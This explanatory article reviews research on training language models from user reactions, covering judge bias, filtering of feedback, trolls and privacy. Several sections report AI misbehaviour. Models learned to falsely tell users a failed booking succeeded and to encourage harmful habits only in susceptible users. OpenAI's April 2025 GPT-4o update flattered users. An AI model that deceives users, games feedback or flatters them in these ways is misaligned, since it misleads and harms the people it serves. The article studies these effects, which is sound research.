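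They had no real conversations about reasoning, so they used 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. A simulated user pointed out the first wrong step in each, which human annotators had already marked. Training on the solutions rewritten in response raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. This method didn't need a model to judge the answers, but few real users could identify the wrong step so reliably.

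*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports smaller gains from training on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, rose from 62.5 to 63.3. Training on a random sample of the same size raised the AlpacaEval win rate to only 50.7 per cent and did not improve the MMLU-Pro score. This is consistent with irrelevant messages acting as random noise, which dilutes the signal without reversing it. The tests did not measure flattery, so they provide little evidence about bias.

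Cloning the recorded answers cut the AlpacaEval win rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent, while learning from the users' replies raised it to 46.1. The answers came from older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

The same method can adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original more than 85 per cent of the time. Language models both played the user and judged the answers.

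### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether knowing what a user complained about helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 WildChat requests in each condition, then fine-tuned two older models on those answers. GPT-4 scored the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench's short questions and WildBench's longer, more detailed requests.

| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
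|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answers guided by the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Learning from the complaints improved both models' scores on the short questions but lowered them on the detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The effect would be systematic, because complaints come from conversations where the first request left something out.

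Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the judges are at fault. They planted errors in 500 good answers, using four methods, and asked models to improve the altered answers with or without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 43 to 78 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 86 to 96 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. With 1,000 pieces of real feedback, the share rose from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

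They then looked at the real cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem. They asked a stronger model which answer was better, and it chose the corrected one only 34 per cent of the time when Gemini had written both answers and 54 per cent when Qwen had written them. Model judges may therefore underrate what users contribute, especially when the judges can't spot the error themselves.

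The planted errors are good evidence for this because the right correction was known. The real data are weaker evidence because an answer counted as fixed if it addressed the user's message, and only one version had been written to do that. A human annotator also barely agreed with the model's verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers but did not train a model on them. The earlier study's results also can't be fully explained by judges not seeing the complaint. Even when Liu and colleagues showed their reward model the complaint, it scored the answer guided by that complaint higher only 48 per cent of the time.

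### Thanks for a failed attempt

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured real success instead of asking a judge. A very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop. Every night it trained on the attempts that seemed to have gone well, which a separate model picked out by reading the simulated customers' reactions. The score, from 0 to 100, was the quality of the purchases on 50 other tasks. It started at about 13 and reached 62 when the model trained on attempts that had truly succeeded.

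With realistic reactions, two of five runs came close to that level, at 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of these three had trained on one to three failures in which the customer politely thanked the assistant before leaving. The model then mostly stopped buying anything.

Kongsilp rebuilt the reader so that it first checks whether the customer gave a clear verdict. This stricter filtering removed the bias. Four of the next five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still mostly correct, so he attributes the decline to the filter leaving too few of them.

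In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. The reader interpreted their messages correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted had failed. Better reading can't remove this bias, because a reaction can't contain information the user never had.

### Learning which users to mislead

If users reward responses that only look successful, training can teach an assistant to produce them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one setting, the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits.

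Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the second setting reward such encouragement. The model still learned it, but used it almost only with those users. A calculation shows why the other 98 per cent didn't outvote them. Say that sensible advice earns 0 from everyone, and encouragement earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. The average rewards are

- encourage everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96
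- encourage nobody: 0
- encourage only susceptible users: +0.02.

Majority feedback protects a susceptible minority only if the model has to treat all users alike. Here the user descriptions contained clues to who was susceptible, so the model could give each group the responses that group rewarded.

Safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

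These experiments show how training on biased ratings affects a model, but they don't measure how common such ratings are. The researchers built the bias into the simulated users, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They ran no test with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provides evidence from real users. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its replies were geared towards pleasing the user. They flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

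The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including those to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy, but it published no experiment that isolates their effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

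Users' preference for flattery is a bias rather than noise, since random clicks would not push the model towards agreement. The same bias probably also hid the problem, because users who reward flattery in training will also reward it in testing. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

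### Hostile users

Some users mislead a model on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in both chat logs they studied. Users were often praising the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Rewarding a model for whatever users praise would therefore encourage it to comply with such requests.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested defences on a simpler task, training a classifier on users' labels to tell safe messages from offensive ones. Half of the users were honest helpers and half were trolls of one kind. The table shows the classifier's error rate, which was 4 per cent when all users were honest.

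| Type of troll | No defence (%) | Removing suspicious labels (%) | Removing suspicious users and labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly at random | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Reverses 80 per cent of labels | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| Sends only offensive messages and calls them safe | 21 | 31 | 28 |

The defences train a model on part of the data and look for labels in the rest that contradict its predictions. Checking all of a user's labels together works better against users who reverse them, because one odd label may be a mistake, but eight odd labels out of ten are probably deliberate.

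The defences backfired against the trolls who called every offensive message safe. Only about a tenth of the messages in the original collection were offensive, so these trolls probably supplied most of the offensive examples. If so, the model meant to detect them learned mainly from their labels, and more data in the same proportions wouldn't help. More data could help against the users who reversed labels, because about 60 per cent of all labels were still correct.

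Poor input is common in real use. Crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of a sample of people's messages to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, to be of poor quality, and 42 per cent of those to be rude or inappropriate. Checking each user's record also improved the detection of trolls among the chatbot's users. But people with unusual needs, or from groups with different ideas of what is offensive, may also repeatedly disagree with the majority, and a filter based on disagreement can't distinguish them from trolls.

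### Consent and whose reactions count

WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Jin and colleagues kept only English conversations of at most ten turns. They also limited the data to users who had between 3 and 100 conversations and gave feedback that a language model classified as meaningful. Each rule has a reason (very heavy use, for example, often comes from automated programs), but together they favour regular users who explain in English what they want. They remove people who leave without commenting and people who struggle through a long conversation.

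This selection can matter as much as the number of reactions. Jin and colleagues' model did better when it learned from 1,268 users than when it learned from the same amount of data from 10 users.

Their method also uses past conversations to write a profile of each user's preferences, which requires more personal information than a thumbs-up. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on people's conversations could leak private details. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* calls for transparency and consent, and acknowledges that its method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

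Kongsilp's small models are meant to train on the user's own phone or computer, so the conversations don't have to leave the device. That would protect privacy, but the defences against trolls depend on comparing different users' reactions, and a model that learns from one person has only that person's reactions.
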